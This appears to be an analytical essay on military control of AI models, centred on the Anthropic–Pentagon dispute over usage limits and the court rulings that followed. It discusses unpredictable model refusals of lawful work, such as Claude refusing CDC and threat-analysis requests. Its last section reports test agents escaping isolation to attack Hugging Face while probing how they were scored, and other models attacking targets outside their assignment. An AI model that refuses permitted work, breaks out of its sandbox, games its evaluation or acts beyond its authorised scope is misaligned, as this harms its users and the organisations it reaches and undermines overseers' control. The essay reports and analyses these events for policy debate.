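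*Machines Under Command*, an essay in The American Mind, a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, proposes a way to limit autonomous weapons without relying on AI models to refuse orders. It would apply the three orders that air-defence crews already use. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The essay would allow the looser orders for attacks on warships in a declared combat zone in the Taiwan Strait. In central Tehran, where soldiers and civilians share the streets, it would require a person to authorise each attack.

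Under this plan, one officer would set the limit and be accountable for it. But a "weapons tight" order depends on identifying targets correctly, which is difficult to guarantee in a trained model. The plan calls for military doctrine to reserve the loosest orders for places where targets are easy to tell apart, but doctrine restrains only the commanders who follow it.

ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills, with exemptions for urgent defence. Operational commanders could waive the rule, so they would still partly set the limit. The West Point cadets had more than five seconds and still accepted some wrong advice from an AI.

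People who favour refusals reasonably argue that commanders don't lose control if the developer announces a refusal in advance, because they can predict it and plan around it as they plan around a missile's range. If a model will never choose human targets by itself, the staff assigns a person to choose them. Submariners wanted torpedoes that disarmed themselves after turning back, partly because they knew exactly when the torpedoes would disarm.

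Refusals that depend on how the model interprets each request are much harder to plan for than fixed ones. Suppose an operation needs 20 pieces of work from a model. If the model always refuses one known piece, the staff gives that piece to someone else. If it has a 1% chance of refusing each piece, the chance of at least one refusal is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), and the staff can't know beforehand which pieces it will refuse.

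Claude has refused requests that its users apparently did not expect it to refuse. In 2025 it turned down some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeal court's record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Analysing an intercepted threat is normal intelligence work, but it can closely resemble a request that a developer would want a public chatbot to refuse.

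Armies already accept some refusals that depend on judgment, because soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. A model that refused to help with a massacre would be doing what the law requires of a soldier. But an officer can ask a soldier why he refused, and a court can later decide whether he was right. Fear of punishment also keeps soldiers' mistaken refusals rare, whereas how often a model refuses depends on its training. Training it to refuse to help with more crimes will usually make it refuse more lawful requests too.

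Senior leaders may still want their subordinates' models to refuse certain orders, much as Kennedy wanted locks on nuclear weapons in the field. But in the Anthropic dispute, the limits would have bound the secretary of war and the president. No one in the chain of command ranks above the president, so the pressure for those limits had to come from outside it, from Congress, the courts or the supplier.

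### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Its usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It granted Anthropic's facilities a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

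That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. He told Michael by email that the limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave" rather than from second-guessing the military. This is the control argument, but here a supplier made it to an armed force, whose civilian leaders rejected it.

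Amodei also gave political reasons. In a public statement on 26 February, he said that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Unlike the reliability argument, this objection would still apply once the models were reliable enough.

Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

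On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic's formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, notes that the government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

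Officials did describe the limits as a form of unreliability. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" and that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. According to his later account, Anthropic's leaders said at a 4 December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. In court, the government defended the designation by arguing that it could no longer trust the company. Judge Lin treated the calls as an offer to permit exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought power beyond its usage policy. Even on her reading, a unit in combat might have had to phone the company for an exception, which resembles the problem Lemnitzer foresaw when he opposed codes held at a distant headquarters.

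The two sides also disagreed about a question an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about an operation. The operation was reportedly the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or its morality. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

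Supporters of the Pentagon described the problem in the same way. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which backs the administration, Thayer (2026) complained in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

In November, Michael gave a simpler explanation on CNBC. He said Anthropic's terms stopped the Pentagon from doing what it needed to do, including battlefield management and weapons development. But according to RedState, Anthropic had allowed Claude to be used for weapons development. Michael may have been describing different terms, or overstating how restrictive the disputed ones were.

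The objectors named in the court order are civilians. The order contains no complaint from a field commander about Claude's performance, and Anthropic presented uncontested evidence that, apart from the talks about limits, its government customers had given only praise. The dispute therefore shows what civilian leaders demanded on behalf of commanders. Officers may have agreed with them, but the order doesn't show whether they did.

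### Whether the limits were built in

The two limits in dispute were mainly contract terms, though people on both sides wrote as if Claude itself would stop a forbidden operation. Anthropic could not enforce the limits technically or see whether users kept to them. Claude Gov has a monitoring program that scores the risk of each prompt, but only the user's side can see the scores, and the program cannot block anything.

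| Limit | Who sets it | What enforces it | Whether a commander can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons control order | The commander | Discipline, or a software setting | Yes, unless higher orders forbid it |
| Usage policy | The supplier, by contract | The courts | No, but the policy cannot physically stop a user who breaks it |
| Filter that blocks requests | Whoever runs the filter | Separate software | Only if the force runs it |
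| Trained refusal | The supplier | The model's learned behaviour | No, except by retraining or replacing the model |

Only a trained refusal or a filter outside the user's control counts as a built-in limit. In September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, focused on trained refusals when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press story carried by myMotherLode, the majority noted Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude that keep the model from doing certain tasks.

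Both descriptions can be true, because training shapes all of Claude's answers while the usage policy covers what people may do with it. But they have different consequences for a commander. If Claude Gov would have obeyed an order to choose targets, the policy created a legal problem but did not reduce the commander's control. If training would have made it refuse, the limit was built into the model and was perhaps unpredictable. The public accounts of the case do not settle what Claude Gov would have done.

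The government's conduct also raises doubts about how much officials feared losing control of Claude. Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply the model only days before he called the company a risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Officials later discussed using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software weaknesses, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

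OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, says it has similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July 2026 company statement that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems", for mass domestic surveillance or for high-stakes automated decisions. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused from Anthropic.

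The wording of the contracts may explain the difference. The department can more easily promise not to use a model for something if it decides what counts as that use. Amodei took this view in a note to his staff, calling the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor on the day his own company lost its government business.

### The court rulings and the contracts

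Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 and the D.C. Circuit on 25 September. The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates its product when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant.

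| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| View of the risk | The government had no articulable reason to expect sabotage | Officials reasonably feared that Claude might refuse lawful tasks |
| Result | Designation unlawful, with a permanent injunction | Designation stays in force |

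Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the department feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the judges found this fear reasonable based on the record. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges also relied on the earlier refusals, although Anthropic had later resolved them. The government had by then given up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery.

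Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the act requires malicious intent. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The judges were deciding whether Hegseth had acted within the law, so their ruling is not a finding that Claude was unreliable. They were also reluctant to second-guess him in wartime. Earlier in the case, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the department obtained vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

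If the ruling stands, other suppliers could also be penalized for building limits into their models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the act against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

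Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

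The Pentagon was already replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials expected to move all classified AI work from Anthropic's models to frontier models tuned for military use by October. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities. In his November interview, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic ruled out.

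The move to military-tuned models is consistent with buyers selecting for obedience, although tuning can also mean teaching a model military vocabulary. Developers in general may face weaker pressure. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, valued at almost $2 trillion, while its two-year Pentagon agreement had been worth at most $200 million. A company with that many other customers can afford to keep refusals that one customer dislikes, unless the government also bars contractors from buying its products.

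### Developers who lost control of their own agents

Commanders clearly want a model to stay within its assigned task, but even the companies that make the models have found this difficult to ensure. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that take actions by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated these agents from the outside world. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

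METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents were pursuing something connected with their task, so they had not simply broken down, but nobody had ordered the attack and their makers had not authorised their methods.

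On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). This lends some support to Amodei's claim that such models are not reliable enough to choose targets, although the tests involved hacking, not weapons.

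Newer models do not necessarily stay within their limits better than older ones. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The model on sale has these safeguards, so the figures measure its underlying tendency rather than what customers would see.

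In September OpenAI dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI gave up an early release because it could not confine the model, which is how the control argument predicts commanders will act. But it had other reasons for caution, including a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and it had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

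The accounts cited here describe responses to these events from developers and a senator, but none from an armed force. A force could have tightened its own tests without announcing it. Officers planning to give agents access to military networks would have a strong reason to tighten tests, because their own systems would be the first that an agent could reach if it strayed from its task.
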